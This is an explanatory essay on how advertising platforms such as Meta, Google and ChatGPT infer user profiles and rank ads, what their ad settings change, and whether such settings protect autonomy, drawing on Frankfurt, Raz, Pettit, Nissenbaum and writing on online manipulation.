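# Can control over inferred advertising profiles protect users' agency?

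## How advertising systems infer who people are and what settings they offer

Targeted advertising uses information about each person to decide which ads they see. Online, much of that information is a record of behaviour, such as pages opened, videos watched to the end and things bought. Search engines, social networks and lately some chatbots fund free or cheap services this way. The trade journalist Rijo reported in *Meta's ad revenue gains 26%* (2026) that Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, earned $63.06 billion of its $64.6 billion revenue from advertising in the third quarter of 2026.

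The services use these records to draw inferences, which are guesses about a person rather than things the person stated. A person's profile on a service consists of these inferences and the behaviour the service has recorded. Many services let people see, correct or switch off some of the inferences behind their ads. People disagree about whether such inference settings can protect a person's agency, meaning the capacity to form one's own aims and act on them. The companies present the settings as control. Critics of the business, including the Harvard scholar Shoshana Zuboff, who calls it surveillance capitalism, think the financial incentives against user control are too strong. Both positions depend on what the systems store about people and on the point at which a setting takes effect.

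### From a pram to a profile

Suppose that Ruth, who is 34 and has no children, visits a baby-goods website to choose a pram for her sister. The shop's pages contain Meta's pixel, a short piece of code that runs in her browser and reports the visit to Meta. The report contains the page's address, the type of event (a product viewed, an item put in the basket, a purchase) and identifiers, usually from cookies, that let Meta match the visit to an account. The shop learns how many sales followed from its ads and can reach the same visitors again later. It can also send the events directly from its own server, bypassing the browser. *Why am I Still Seeing This* (Castleman and Korolova, 2024), a study of Facebook's ad settings, lists such server-side tools among Meta's responses to tighter privacy rules, such as Apple's policy that iPhone apps must ask before they track people.

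A page address alone can reveal a lot about a visitor. In *Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?*, Zoltan (2026) describes a test of American telehealth sites in which OpenAI's pixel sent the company the full address of a page about erectile dysfunction.

Meta logs Ruth's account, the pram and the time of her visit, but nothing about her sister. This kind of tracking is common enough that Castleman and Korolova used it in their experiment. They chose parenting advertisers whose sites carried Meta's pixel and asked 62 participants who had seen no parenting ads to browse those sites.

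### Labels people can read and numbers they cannot

Ruth gave the service some of the information it holds about her, such as her date of birth when she signed up. She knows what she entered and can change it.

After Ruth visits the pram page, the service may also attach a readable interest label to her, such as "parenting". Labels date from a time when advertisers did most of the choosing. A pram maker ticked boxes for an interest, an age range and a city, and the platform needed a list of people who matched each one. Because advertisers had to understand the boxes, users can understand them too, and a settings page can display them. Ruth would see at once that "parenting" was wrong.

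The delivery model, the machine-learning system that predicts how each person will respond to each ad and so decides who sees it, works from different information. For years Meta's version used thousands of signals that engineers had designed by hand. *Sequence learning* (2024), a post on Meta's engineering blog, reports that the model now learns its own representation of a person directly from the sequence of things the person did, including conversions (purchases, sign-ups or other actions the advertiser wants). Meta's *Training GEM at LLM scale* (2026) reports that the current model, GEM, has trillions of embedding parameters. Its inputs include a person's activity history and location, and a representation of the ad. Facebook, Instagram and Reels used to have separate prediction systems, but one central model now covers them all and helps train the hundreds of smaller models that serve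 ads in real time, according to Rijo (2026), in *Meta says its GEM ads model lifted conversions 18.9% across its apps*.

An embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a person or a thing, and advertising systems can use embeddings to predict what people will buy. In a toy example with three numbers, Ruth is (0.9, −0.2, 0.4) and the pram ad is (1.0, 0.1, 0.5). The system multiplies the lists position by position and adds the results, which gives 1.08. It then subtracts a constant, here 6, because purchases are rare. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns the result, x = −4.92, into a purchase probability of about 0.7%. For Ruth's neighbour, at (−0.8, 0.5, 0.1), the probability is about 0.12%. Training adjusts all the numbers, over an enormous record of past ads, until the probabilities fit what people did.

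None of the three positions means "parent". The first might be high both for people who look at prams and for people who look at garden furniture in April, and a real model has far more than three positions. Ruth therefore has no entry to read and dispute, as she could with the label "parenting". The model can also make predictions about her without determining whether she is a mother. A woman shopping for her sister's baby is more likely than most people to buy a pram, so the model can predict her behaviour well even if the label "parenting" is wrong.

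### The auction

When Ruth opens Instagram that evening, Meta holds an auction for the next ad slot in her feed, as it does billions of times a day across its platforms, according to The Keyword's *Meta uses automated auctions to deliver ads on Facebook and Instagram*. The system has milliseconds in which to retrieve and rank thousands of ads, as Meta's *From user sequences to scaling laws* (2026) explains. Graphed's *What is Facebook Ad Bidding?*, a guide for advertisers, gives the ranking rule in simple form:

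value of an ad = bid × predicted response rate + quality

The bid is what the advertiser will pay for the result it wants, say $20 for the sale of a pram. Advertisers can set it by hand, but by default Meta sets it for them within their budget, as Jon Loomer's *How to win the Meta ad auction* notes.

The delivery model produces the predicted response rate, the estimated probability that this person will do what the advertiser wants after seeing this ad. According to Loomer, its inputs include the kinds of content the person has engaged with before, from whom, in what format and where. Multiplying the bid by this rate gives the expected value of showing the ad once. At a rate of seven in a thousand, a $20 bid for a sale is worth 14 cents per showing.

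Quality is the platform's adjustment for how people respond to the ad. An ad that many people hide or report loses value, and a relevant, well-made ad gains some. Without this adjustment, an advertiser with enough money could fill feeds with ads people dislike.

In a made-up example of how the parts trade off, the pram shop bids $20 and its ad has a quality term of 1 cent. A meal-kit company bids $4 for a sign-up, its ad has a quality term of 2 cents, and the model gives both women a 1% chance of signing up.

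| | Pram ad | Meal-kit ad | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | $20 × 0.7% + $0.01 = $0.15 | $4 × 1% + $0.02 = $0.06 | Pram |
| Her neighbour | $20 × 0.12% + $0.01 = $0.034 | $4 × 1% + $0.02 = $0.06 | Meal kit |

The bids and quality terms are the same in both rows. Only the predicted response differs, and the profile affects the auction through that prediction. To win the neighbour's slot, the pram shop would have to bid nearly $42 a sale, more than twice what it offers.

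Google's display network, which places ads on other companies' websites, works similarly. Google's *About the Display Network ad auction* describes a ranking by bids, campaign goals and a quality score. Advertisers can choose to pay only for conversions, in which case Google earns nothing from an ad that leads to no sale, so it has a direct financial interest in predicting well. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), the finance chief, Susan Li, reported that the average price of an ad had risen 12% in a year and named better ad performance as one reason. Li also announced Meta Generative Recommender, which uses large language models to consider the ads and a person's preferences together and predict the best ad, instead of scoring every possible ad separately as the older method did.

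### Who picks the audience

Choosing an audience by ticking boxes, as the pram maker does, is now rather old-fashioned. Lookalike audiences were a big step away from it. An advertiser uploads a list of existing customers, and the platform compares them with everyone else in its data and returns a much larger group of the accounts that resemble them most. If the pram maker's customers behave like Ruth, its ads will start to reach people who have never opened a pram website. The pram maker does not learn how these people resemble its customers.

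With an AI-selected audience, the delivery model picks the people, and the advertiser need not supply a starting list or detailed criteria. Meta sells this as Advantage+ audience. Castleman and Korolova say it draws on past conversions, browsing behaviour and the ad interactions of users whom the algorithm treats as similar. They trace the shift to several pressures. Apple's policy cut the data that advertisers could pass along. Legal settlements over discrimination in job ads (2018) and housing ads (2022), together with public pressure over political ads, led Facebook to remove thousands of targeting categories between 2022 and 2024. Facebook therefore removed some of the readable categories because people had used them to discriminate, a reason unrelated to hiding things from users.

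By June 2026, advertisers needed to give Meta only context and guidance, and its platform did the rest, according to Hale (2026), *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools*. Li told investors in July that Advantage+ had passed an annual revenue run-rate of $75 billion, the yearly total if sales continue at the current pace. The figure was $60 billion in the third quarter of 2025, according to PPC Land's *Meta profit drops 8% to $15.8bn as legal charges hit ad gains*. Meta's advertising revenue was $59.4 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about $238 billion a year, so Advantage+ accounts for a little under a third. That overstates the share of advertising with AI-selected audiences, because Advantage+ also automates where ads appear and how a campaign spends its budget. But even when advertisers select audience categories themselves, they only set a boundary,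 and the delivery model decides who within it sees the ad.

### What a person can change

The settings differ in what they let a person do. Some only let her look, for instance at a list of her interest labels or an explanation attached to an ad. Others let her correct an entry, ask to see less of a topic, or clear what the service has stored so far. A broader switch turns off personalisation, so the service stops using the profile to choose ads. She may also be able to avoid ads altogether, by paying or by accepting a more limited service. Ruth could use almost any of these against the pram ads, and each would act at a different point on the path from shop to feed.

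ChatGPT is a good example because OpenAI built its advertising recently and documents the settings on one page. OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026 (*Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026), and Zoltan counts 89 countries where they were available from 21 October. The ads appear below an answer, with a label, for adults on the Free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month in the United States. OpenAI states that the ads run on separate systems from the chat model and do not influence its answers, and that advertisers receive only totals such as views and clicks. Ads do not appear near conversations about health, mental health or politics, or in accounts that OpenAI believes belong to minors. OpenAI identifies those accounts by combining the age a person states with a prediction from signals such as times of use and general topics of conversation, so here it uses an inference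 to withhold ads.

Say Ruth asks ChatGPT which prams fit in a small car. The ad system uses the subject and intent of the conversation, the text and landing page of each ad, and the hints and targeting choices that advertisers supply. Personalisation, which is on by default where OpenAI offers it, can add her past chats, the memories ChatGPT has saved about her, and how she reacted to earlier ads. If several ads qualify, relevance and advertisers' bids both affect their order, though the February announcement mentioned only relevance. The settings below come from OpenAI's help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*.

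| What Ruth does | What changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Opens History and Topics, or "About this ad" | She sees which ads she has had, the topics OpenAI uses, and why an ad appeared | The ads themselves |
| Hides or reports an ad | That ad goes away | Other ads; with personalisation on, her reaction can inform them |
| Deletes her ads data | Ads history and topics stop informing ads, and OpenAI removes them within about 30 days | Her chats |
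| Turns off "Past chats and memory" | Older conversations and memories no longer feed the ads | The current chat and her reactions to ads |
| Turns off "Personalize ads" | Other chats, ads history and topics all drop out | Ads that follow the current chat, with general location and language |
| Chooses Ads-Free on the Free plan | No ads | Fewer messages, and no access to some tools such as image generation |
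| Pays for Plus ($20 a month in the US) or Pro | No ads | The bill |

OpenAI's list has no option to edit individual topics. Ruth can view her topics and delete them all along with her ads history, but she cannot change "parenting" to "gifts". She could also easily miss that if she deletes her ads data but leaves "Past chats and memory" on, the system can still draw on her conversation about prams.

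With personalisation off, Ruth sees contextual ads, which are chosen from what is on the screen now rather than from a profile of her. Car magazines have always carried ads of this sort, but a chatbot conversation can contain far more personal detail. By the end of a long one, Ruth may have typed in her budget, her sister's due date and the size of the flat, all of which belong to the current chat. OpenAI has not initially offered personalised ads in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, so its ads there are based mainly on the current chat.

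Ruth can remove ads without paying by opening Settings, then Ads controls, selecting "Change plan to go ad-free", choosing to reduce her message limits, and confirming. She may also lose image generation and deep research, the tool that compiles longer reports. When she later hits a limit, ChatGPT may show a banner that offers a paid upgrade or a return to ads. A Go subscriber, who already pays, must drop back to the Free plan to remove ads this way.

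Google's ad controls are in My Ad Center, where the main switch is called "Personalized ads". According to Zoltan, who checked the companies' help pages on 6 December 2026, Google chooses the ads in and around AI answers in Search using both the search and the user's ad profile, unless the switch is off, in which case it still uses the search but not the profile. ChatGPT's setting works similarly, with the chat in place of the search. When My Ad Center opened in 2022, it also included an option to limit ads about pregnancy and parenting, which would suit Ruth.

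Meta's controls reflect a period when advertisers chose audiences by ticking boxes. A person can mark an ad topic "See less" but cannot remove it outright. According to the help text that Castleman and Korolova reproduce, the person will then see fewer ads on the topic, though some may still appear, and advertisers will no longer be able to target them by an interest in it. Each ad also has a "Why am I seeing this ad?" panel, introduced in 2014, which lists the advertiser's choices and, since 2023, some of the user's own activity. Both tools are best suited to ads for which the advertiser has chosen a topic. When the delivery model has chosen the person, Castleman and Korolova suspect that a "See less" mark has no clear way to affect the decision. In their 2024 audit, these marks did not significantly reduce ads on the marked topics. In Europe, Meta has also shown users consent screens that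 offer a subscription without ads.

A newer Meta control, Instagram's "Your Algo" page, lets people write in ordinary language what they want to see more or less of, and adjusts the posts it recommends. Li described it as a control over content and did not mention ads, though Meta is also building models meant to power both recommendations and ads. Outside the EU, the UK and South Korea, what people type or say to Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can shape the ads they see on Facebook and Instagram, except on topics that Meta lists as sensitive. Zoltan found no setting to turn this off and could recommend only keeping WhatsApp out of the Accounts Center, the page where Meta links a person's accounts across its apps.

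## What agency is and what a setting must do to protect it

Ruth can hide a pram ad, delete her ads data or pay to have no ads. Whether any of this protects her agency depends on what agency requires. If it requires only forming aims and acting on them, nearly every adult with a phone has it. Most of the philosophical work concerns autonomy, or self-government, which is more demanding. An autonomous person acts on motives she would endorse on reflection, has adequate options, and is not subject to another's will. Each of these conditions has its supporters, and philosophers who insist on one often reject another.

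### Motives of one's own

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt starts from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. A woman may want to check her phone and also want to be rid of that urge. The urge is a first-order desire, and the wish to lose it is a second-order desire. Frankfurt calls the desire that actually moves a person to act her will. Someone who wants a certain desire to be her will has a second-order volition, and her will is free if she can have the will she wants. Frankfurt calls a creature without second-order volitions a wanton. It may reason very well about how to get what it wants, but it does not care which of its desires moves it to act.

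The paper's best-known example compares three addicts who cannot resist a drug. The unwilling addict hates the craving and fights it, but always gives in. The wanton addict has no view about the craving. The willing addict is delighted with it and would try to bring it back if it faded. Frankfurt concludes that the willing addict's will is not free, because he would act on the craving whether or not he wanted to, but that he still takes the drug freely, because he wants to act on it. So on this account a person can act freely without having any alternative, which matters a good deal for people who are happy with their ads.

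The philosopher Gerald Dworkin also located autonomy in people's capacity to reflect on their desires. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* similarly defines autonomy as the capacity to assess one's basic desires and values critically, revise them if there is reason to, and act on the ones that survive. Dworkin differs from Frankfurt in asking how the person came to endorse a desire. A hypnotist could implant both a desire and the approval of it, and on Frankfurt's account the victim would seem to be autonomous. Dworkin therefore requires procedural independence, which means that nobody has subverted the reflection itself. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) separates "structural" theorists such as Frankfurt, who look at how a person's desires fit together now, from "procedural" theorists such as Dworkin and John Christman. Christman's test, which is easy to apply to advertising,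 is whether a person would feel alienated from a desire if she thought about how she came to have it.

Both versions need a reason to give second-order desires more authority than first-order ones. Years of bullying or deception may distort a person's considered judgements as much as her impulses, and appealing to a third-order desire only raises the same question about that desire. Frankfurt answers that a person can commit herself to a desire so decisively that no further question remains. Critics reply that pressure can produce decisive commitments too.

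### Options, other people and power

Joseph Raz holds that autonomy depends on people's circumstances as well as their minds. Davradou and Wood (2000), in *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics*, list the three conditions of autonomy from Raz's book *The Morality of Freedom* (1986): appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence. Raz illustrates adequacy with two imagined people. A man trapped in a pit has enough food but can decide only such things as when to sleep and whether to scratch his ear. A woman shares a desert island with a wild animal that hunts her constantly, so every choice she makes is about staying alive. Neither is autonomous, although both make choices. Independence means freedom from coercion and manipulation. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy*, a recent reading of the book, argues from its treatment of coercion that Raz's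 account is deeply relational, meaning that it makes autonomy depend on how people relate to one another.

Feminist philosophers had been developing that idea directly. Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar's collection *Relational Autonomy* (2000) gave the approach its name. The approach starts from the premise that families, class, race and gender shape people, so a theory of autonomy cannot begin with an isolated chooser. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* explains that some relational theorists say only that social conditions cause people to develop or lose the skills autonomy needs, while others consider the conditions part of autonomy itself. Marina Oshana, who is in the second group, argues that autonomy requires actual power over the important matters of one's life, so a feudal serf lacks it however thoughtfully he accepts his lord's protection.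 Mackenzie later proposed that the rival theories describe separate dimensions of autonomy: self-determination (opportunities), self-governance (skills) and self-authorisation (regarding oneself as entitled to decide).

Philip Pettit thinks that being left alone is not enough to make someone free. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy / Justice 143* quotes the definition of domination from his *Republicanism* (1997), in which one agent dominates another when it has power over the other, in particular the power to interfere on an arbitrary basis. Interference is arbitrary when the powerful party need not justify it or consider the other's interests. Pettit's favourite example is a slave whose kindly owner never interferes. The slave can do as he likes, but only while the owner allows it. The owner's goodwill is not a safeguard because it can change, so the slave needs an outside check on the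 owner's power.

The philosopher Jonah Goldwater denies that these cases show what Pettit claims. He argues that they do contain interference, so the older liberal idea of freedom as non-interference can explain them. A reviewer of Pettit's later book *Just Freedom* in Times Higher Education makes the milder point that non-domination comes in degrees and is not the only good.

### Control over information, or its proper flow

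Companies usually describe inference settings as privacy controls. That description reflects an idea from the American legal scholar Alan Westin, who defined privacy in *Privacy and Freedom* (1967) as people's claim to decide for themselves when, how and to what extent others learn about them. On this view, giving people a good settings page comes close to giving them privacy.

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, rejects the view that privacy is control. Her theory of contextual integrity, set out in full in *Privacy in Context* (2010), asks whether information flows in a way that fits the norms of the context it came from. That depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is and the terms on which it is shared. A patient who tells her doctor that she is pregnant expects the doctor to keep it confidential. If a pharmacy's website passes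 the same fact to an advertising company, the flow breaks those norms, and a consent box she ticked on the site does not obviously repair the breach. A flow can also respect privacy without the patient's control. Doctors in many countries must report certain infectious diseases, and few people think this violates the patient's privacy.

Westin and Nissenbaum therefore disagree about whether a person's permission is what makes a flow of information acceptable. Westin's view has the advantage of letting people differ, since some users find intrusive what others find convenient. Nissenbaum's view doesn't require each user to monitor hundreds of companies, but it depends on settled norms, and there hasn't been time to settle any for what people type into a chatbot. It also runs the risk that twenty years of tracking will itself become the norm. Nissenbaum replies that we can still judge an entrenched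 practice by the purposes of its context, such as health in medicine.

"Control" also covers several things. Ruth controls data when she clears her history or blocks the shop's pixel. She would control an inference if she could change "parenting" to "gifts", and she controls the use of both when she turns personalisation off. A fourth kind is control over the surroundings in which she chooses, which include how many ads the feed contains, what the defaults are, whether an ad-free version exists and what it costs. Having one kind of control does not give her the others. She can delete a page visit after the delivery model has learned from it, or correct a label the model never uses. Settings pages deal almost entirely with data, inferences and use, while Raz's options and Pettit's worries about power mostly concern the surroundings.

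### A pregnancy that ended

Suppose Hannah was pregnant and a service inferred this from what she read and bought. The pregnancy ended in its eleventh week, but she still sees ads for cots. The system may also infer the loss from her later searches and show her ads for counselling instead. She does not want advertisers to use either fact. Both inferences would be accurate when made, so a right to correct mistakes would help her little.

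Nissenbaum's theory fits the case best. Information about a pregnancy has passed from the places where Hannah was a patient or a customer into an auction for her attention, which the norms of those places don't allow. Westin's idea has to be extended to fit. Hannah chose to visit each page, and in that sense controlled what she disclosed, but she never disclosed the conclusion drawn from those visits. A claim to decide what others learn has to cover what they can work out, or it misses most of what advertising systems do.

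More surprisingly, little follows from the theories about motives. The cot ads do not make Hannah want a cot. If she had resolved to stop looking at baby things and the ads kept drawing her back, she would mildly resemble Frankfurt's unwilling addict. Otherwise the ads leave her will as free as it was before. Raz's conditions seem satisfied too, unless she can escape the ads only by leaving the app where her family and friends are.

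The relational theorist Carolyn McLeod, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's feminist entry describes, discusses a similar case. Anna miscarried at six weeks and could not find words for what she felt. People around such women say that it could have been worse, or treat the loss as no reason to grieve, and McLeod argues that this wears down the self-trust that autonomy needs. Her argument applies only partly to the cot ad, because the system that chose it, unlike a relative, has no attitude to Hannah. It is a stronger criticism of the people who design a settings page that lists pregnancy but gives users no way to say that it is over.

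Pettit would object that the company decides whether Hannah sees ads for cots, counselling or neither, and that she has to hope it chooses decently. Even those who doubt that this makes her unfree could agree on the practical remedy, which is control over how her profile is used.

### Someone who likes the ads

Tom has never opened the settings. He likes the ads, which are mostly for bicycle parts, and has bought several things he is still pleased with.

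Frankfurt would ask whether Tom wants to be someone whom these ads move. If he does, he buys freely, even if he could not have avoided the ads. He need not have agonised over it, since Frankfurt allows that a person's will may match his higher-order wishes without struggle or forethought. If Tom has no preference about what moves him, he is what Frankfurt calls a wanton in this part of his life, as most people are in most parts of theirs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) reports Sarah Buss's point, which also favours Tom, that acting on a whim can express a person's deepest cares better than a choice he has examined.

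Frankfurt adds, however, that a person can feel a lack of freedom on realising that the match between his will and his wishes is "only a happy chance". Tom's may be a happy chance too, though he hasn't realised it. Christman's test would be to explain to Tom how the delivery model ranked him by his likely response, and see whether he then feels differently about the last three things he bought. For Dworkin, the verdict would also depend on whether the ads influenced Tom through his judgement or by manipulation, which bypasses or exploits it.

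Paul Benson, another philosopher in the relational debate, describes an eighteen-year-old student who does well and has many friends, but regularly feels bad about her looks and spends a great deal of time and money on them. She has adopted the fashion industry's standards as her own. If she, too, likes her ads, which are for cosmetics, she will often count as autonomous on purely procedural theories, because she may well endorse her preference on reflection. Benson thinks the standards are too deeply ingrained for her to have resisted them, even if she had noticed herself adopting them. People may also like personalised ads partly because they see no way of doing without them, much as Jon Elster's fox decides that he never wanted the grapes he cannot reach.

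This reasoning is dangerous because it lets a critic dismiss any contentment he dislikes. Feminist philosophers have debated this danger, usually over much weightier choices, and several hold that it is disrespectful to tell a competent woman that her considered preference is not really hers. The same caution should apply to Tom. His never opening the settings page is no evidence that the ads harm him. But the fact that he likes the ads doesn't show that he would like how they reached him.

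On the remaining accounts, Tom's mood doesn't matter. What matters for Nissenbaum is whether his data flows appropriately, and for Pettit, what the company could do with it. On Westin's view, Tom has privacy if control means having the power to decide, but this is doubtful if control means actually deciding. Raz's view gives a reason to prefer the first reading, since an option that someone never takes is still an option. The number of people who use a setting is therefore a poor measure of its worth.

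### An excellent switch that could vanish

The last case is an imaginary service whose founder feels honour-bound to protect privacy. Users can turn off all use of inferences for advertising with one tap. The switch works completely, everyone understands it, and using it doesn't make the service worse. But the terms allow the company to change any feature at any time, and no law prevents this.

Nothing is wrong with this arrangement according to the theories about motives, and Westin and Nissenbaum would have little to object to today. Pettit would object because users have control only with the founder's permission, as a slave does with his owner's. The switch could disappear in an afternoon if the founder sells the company or runs short of money. Oshana's serf example suggests a similar verdict, although Oshana is concerned with power over the main matters of a life, which ad settings seldom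 affect.

A liberal who follows Goldwater would look for interference that is already happening, and would struggle to find any here. On that view, users lose nothing until the company withdraws the switch. It also counts against Pettit that a slave cannot leave, whereas a user can generally change search engines in a minute. How dominated users are depends on how hard it is to leave, and it is much harder to leave a network that their relatives, customers or sports club use to arrange everything, or a service that holds ten years of their photographs and messages.

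Even if "domination" is too strong a word, the founder's switch falls short, because people plan around protections. Someone who searches freely about her health because the switch is off is relying on it. If the company has kept the records, a later change of policy can expose the searches she made under the old one, and she cannot take them back. It therefore makes sense to ask about the company's power before anyone has misused it.

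### Four conditions

The cases suggest that an inference setting must meet four conditions to protect agency: effect, understanding, free refusal and security. This list is a synthesis that none of these philosophers proposed, and some of them would reject parts of it.

A setting has effect if it changes the part of the system's behaviour that the person used it to change. Oshana's demand for actual power supports this, and so does Westin's idea of control, since a claim to decide means little if the system ignores the decision. Frankfurt notes that someone who has lost the freedom to act without knowing it may have a will as free as before. A setting that did nothing would leave a person in that state. She would form her preference, press the button and feel in charge, but the ads would not change. So a feeling of control is not evidence of effect. Hannah's case shows that the effect has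 to extend to ad delivery, since changing a readable label is not enough if the delivery model can reach the same result from her behaviour.

Understanding means that the person can find the setting and foresee what will happen if she uses it. This requirement follows from definitions of agency that centre on critical reflection, because nobody can reflect on a choice she does not know she has. It also follows from the skills that Mackenzie includes in self-governance. Ruth should be able to tell, for example, whether the pram ads will stop, without knowing what an embedding is. ChatGPT has separate controls for ads data and past chats, which makes it easy to misjudge whether the ads will stop.

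Free refusal means that saying no leaves an acceptable alternative. This is Raz's condition of adequate options, and the man in the pit shows that having many choices is not enough to meet it. A page with forty switches for ad topics and no way to refuse profiling offers choices about as poor as his. An acceptable alternative may still have drawbacks, such as a modest fee or a somewhat slower service, but losing touch with one's family or the tools of one's job is not acceptable. A fee that is small for one household is also large for another. Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, argues that adequate options require considerably more than people commonly think. That would make the condition harder to meet, but Wall also sees no plausible case for guaranteeing everyone an adequate range of options, which weakens any claim that each service owes each user one.

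Frankfurt poses the strongest objection to this condition, because he argues that a willing addict acts freely even with no alternative. Likewise, if Tom endorses his ads, he may be acting freely whether or not he could have refused them. But a setting is for people who want something different, such as Hannah, or Tom if he changes his mind. The company also cannot tell from the outside whether a user is willing or has merely given up.

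Security means that the company cannot withdraw the setting or make it ineffective at will. The second danger is more likely. The company could leave the switch on the page but move the same data to a system the switch does not control. Pettit's account supports this condition most directly, and implies that the company must be subject to a check it does not control, such as a law enforced by a regulator, an enforceable contract, or a technical block on the user's own device. The company may still change the setting, but it must have to answer to somebody first. Those who side with Goldwater can treat security as a sensible precaution rather than a part of freedom, and would give it less weight where users can easily leave the service.

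Some conditions matter more than others. A setting that has no effect protects nothing, however clear and permanent it is. A setting that lacks only security still protects people for the time being, and one that few people understand still protects those few. Nissenbaum would add that a setting can meet all four conditions and still leave an improper flow of information in place for everyone who does not use it. A service that never profiled anyone would not need such a setting. We can therefore use the four conditions to judge whether a setting protects agency, but not whether a setting is the best way to protect it.

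### Do the conditions demand too much?

Hardly any everyday choices seem to meet all four. A person who buys bread does not understand the supply chain, may have only one shop within walking distance, and cannot stop the baker from changing the recipe. She is surely still acting autonomously, so it seems unfair to ask more of an ad setting.

Part of the answer is that the conditions test what a particular setting adds to a person's autonomy in a particular matter, not whether the person is autonomous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's general entry distinguishes basic autonomy, the status of a responsible person who can speak for herself, from ideal autonomy, which perhaps nobody reaches. Any plausible account of basic autonomy has to include most adults, and Ruth, Hannah and Tom all have it whatever the settings page looks like. The entry also notes that a person can be autonomous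 in general but lack autonomy in one matter, as an addicted smoker does with cigarettes. Advertising companies offer their settings as a means of control, which a baker does not do with a recipe.

The customer buying bread also has more protection than it first appears, and she relies on it without noticing. She knows roughly what a loaf will do for her, she can eat something else, and food law protects her whether or not the baker is honest.

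A harder version of the objection comes from philosophers who want a minimal notion of autonomy. Uma Narayan holds that a normal adult's choice is autonomous if she has no serious impairment and nobody has literally coerced her. By that standard, everyone who taps "accept" chooses autonomously, and there may be nothing left for a setting to protect. Narayan wants to limit when the state may override people's choices, and a minimal standard is sensible for that purpose. But giving Tom a working switch doesn't override any of his choices. A rule forbidding him to trade his data for a free service would, so anyone who proposes one has to answer her argument.

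The objection is partly right. Insisting on all four conditions in full for ads about garden chairs would be wasteful, and a company that had to seek a regulator's approval before changing any menu would improve its menus slowly. The conditions should apply more strictly when the stakes are higher. Hannah's pregnancy justifies a strict standard, and so do debt, illness and addiction. But a delivery model does not sort its signals into trivial and serious ones, so a switch that covered only the sensitive subjects would depend on someone, most likely the company, to recognise them.

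## Three ways targeted advertising may threaten agency

Strict standards for settings that deal with pregnancy, debt or illness make sense only if advertising can harm the people it targets. Critics allege three harms. Ads may manipulate people into choices that are not fully their own. The inferences used to target ads may upset or constrain people who never buy anything. Services funded by advertising may take more of people's attention than they want to give. Each allegation needs its own evidence, because a person can suffer one of these harms without the others.

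### The argument that targeting manipulates

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, give the manipulation charge its most careful form. (Nissenbaum is the philosopher behind contextual integrity.) Their argument has four steps:

1. Manipulating people means influencing their decisions in a way that is hidden from them.
2. People cannot weigh, resist or allow for an influence they do not know about.
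3. Autonomy requires deciding for reasons one can endorse as one's own, so hidden influence damages it, even when the decision turns out well.
4. Online services can find out people's individual weak points and act on them unnoticed.

If all four are true, advertising that secretly works on a person's weak points damages that person's autonomy.

The argument depends mostly on its first step. People who are persuaded or coerced know what is going on. A manager who offers overtime pay persuades the staff, and one who threatens to sack them coerces them, but either way they know why they are staying late. To show how manipulation differs, the article describes someone who loves martinis but ought not to drink. Some friends set out superb martinis in plain view. They may tempt the person, but this isn't manipulation, because the person can see what they are doing. Other friends know that the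 person worries about gaining weight, and quietly post articles about the calories in alcohol where the person will find them. These friends have manipulated the person, even though the person stays sober, which is the better outcome.

"Hidden" has to mean more than "not fully understood", since nobody knows everything that influences them. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein asked whether a government that puts gruesome pictures on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues think it need not, because smokers can guess why the pictures are there and roughly what they are meant to do. The influence would be hidden if the alcohol lobby had paid for the pictures to drive smokers towards drink. So an influence counts as hidden when it violates assumptions that people can normally rely on.

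By that test, Ruth's pram ads are fairly innocent. She looked at prams and then saw ads for them, and she can guess why. The article's clearest example of manipulation comes from a Facebook strategy document that an Australian newspaper obtained in 2017. According to the newspaper, the document described how the company could tell when users as young as fourteen felt stressed, useless or a failure, and how advertisers could reach them at such moments. Facebook denied that it offered tools to target people by their emotional state. Susser and colleagues judge that the practice, if it happened, was undoubtedly manipulative.

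They assess practices rather than single purchases because it is nearly impossible to establish what moved a particular buyer. They look for hiddenness, exploitation of a weakness, and targeting. Only hiddenness is strictly necessary, and close targeting makes matters worse. Tom's bicycle ads show how one campaign could be partly open and partly hidden. He knows that he sees them because he likes bicycles. If the delivery model had also learned that he spends most freely late on Sunday nights, and showed him more of the ads then, he would be very unlikely to guess it.

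### Objections to the argument

Ordinary persuasion exploits weakness too. Supermarkets put sweets by the till, and perfume companies have sold romance for a century. In *The Hidden Persuaders* (1957), Vance Packard accused advertisers of working on hidden frailties. Susser and colleagues accept that society has tolerated some practices it should not have. They add that a billboard or television ad works on weaknesses nearly everyone shares, while an online system can work on those of one person. This difference is real but one of degree, and its size depends on how much a profile adds to an ad's power.

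Another objection is that hiddenness is the wrong test for manipulation. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, points out that a patient may never notice what a nurse does during an operation, yet nobody would call the nurse a manipulator. A guilt trip, on the other hand, can be obvious and still manipulative. Susser and colleagues reply that a person who sees the guilt trip coming either cannot resist it, which makes it coercion, or gives in for bad reasons, which makes it persuasion. Klenk thinks this excludes cases that the word "manipulation" plainly covers. He proposes that manipulation is careless influence, in which the manipulator wants a certain response and does not care whether the method shows the other person a reason to respond that way.

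This matters for advertising because Susser and colleagues also count influence as manipulation only if somebody intends it to be hidden. Nobody at Meta may ever have decided that Tom should see ads on Sunday nights. Engineers asked for a model that produces purchases, and the model learned the pattern from the data. On a strict reading of Susser and colleagues' account, that is not manipulation. On Klenk's account it could well be, since the company built the system to get a response and did not ask whether Tom had reason to give it. But Klenk's account also seems to count a great many billboards as manipulative, so it is less useful for picking out the ads that should worry us.

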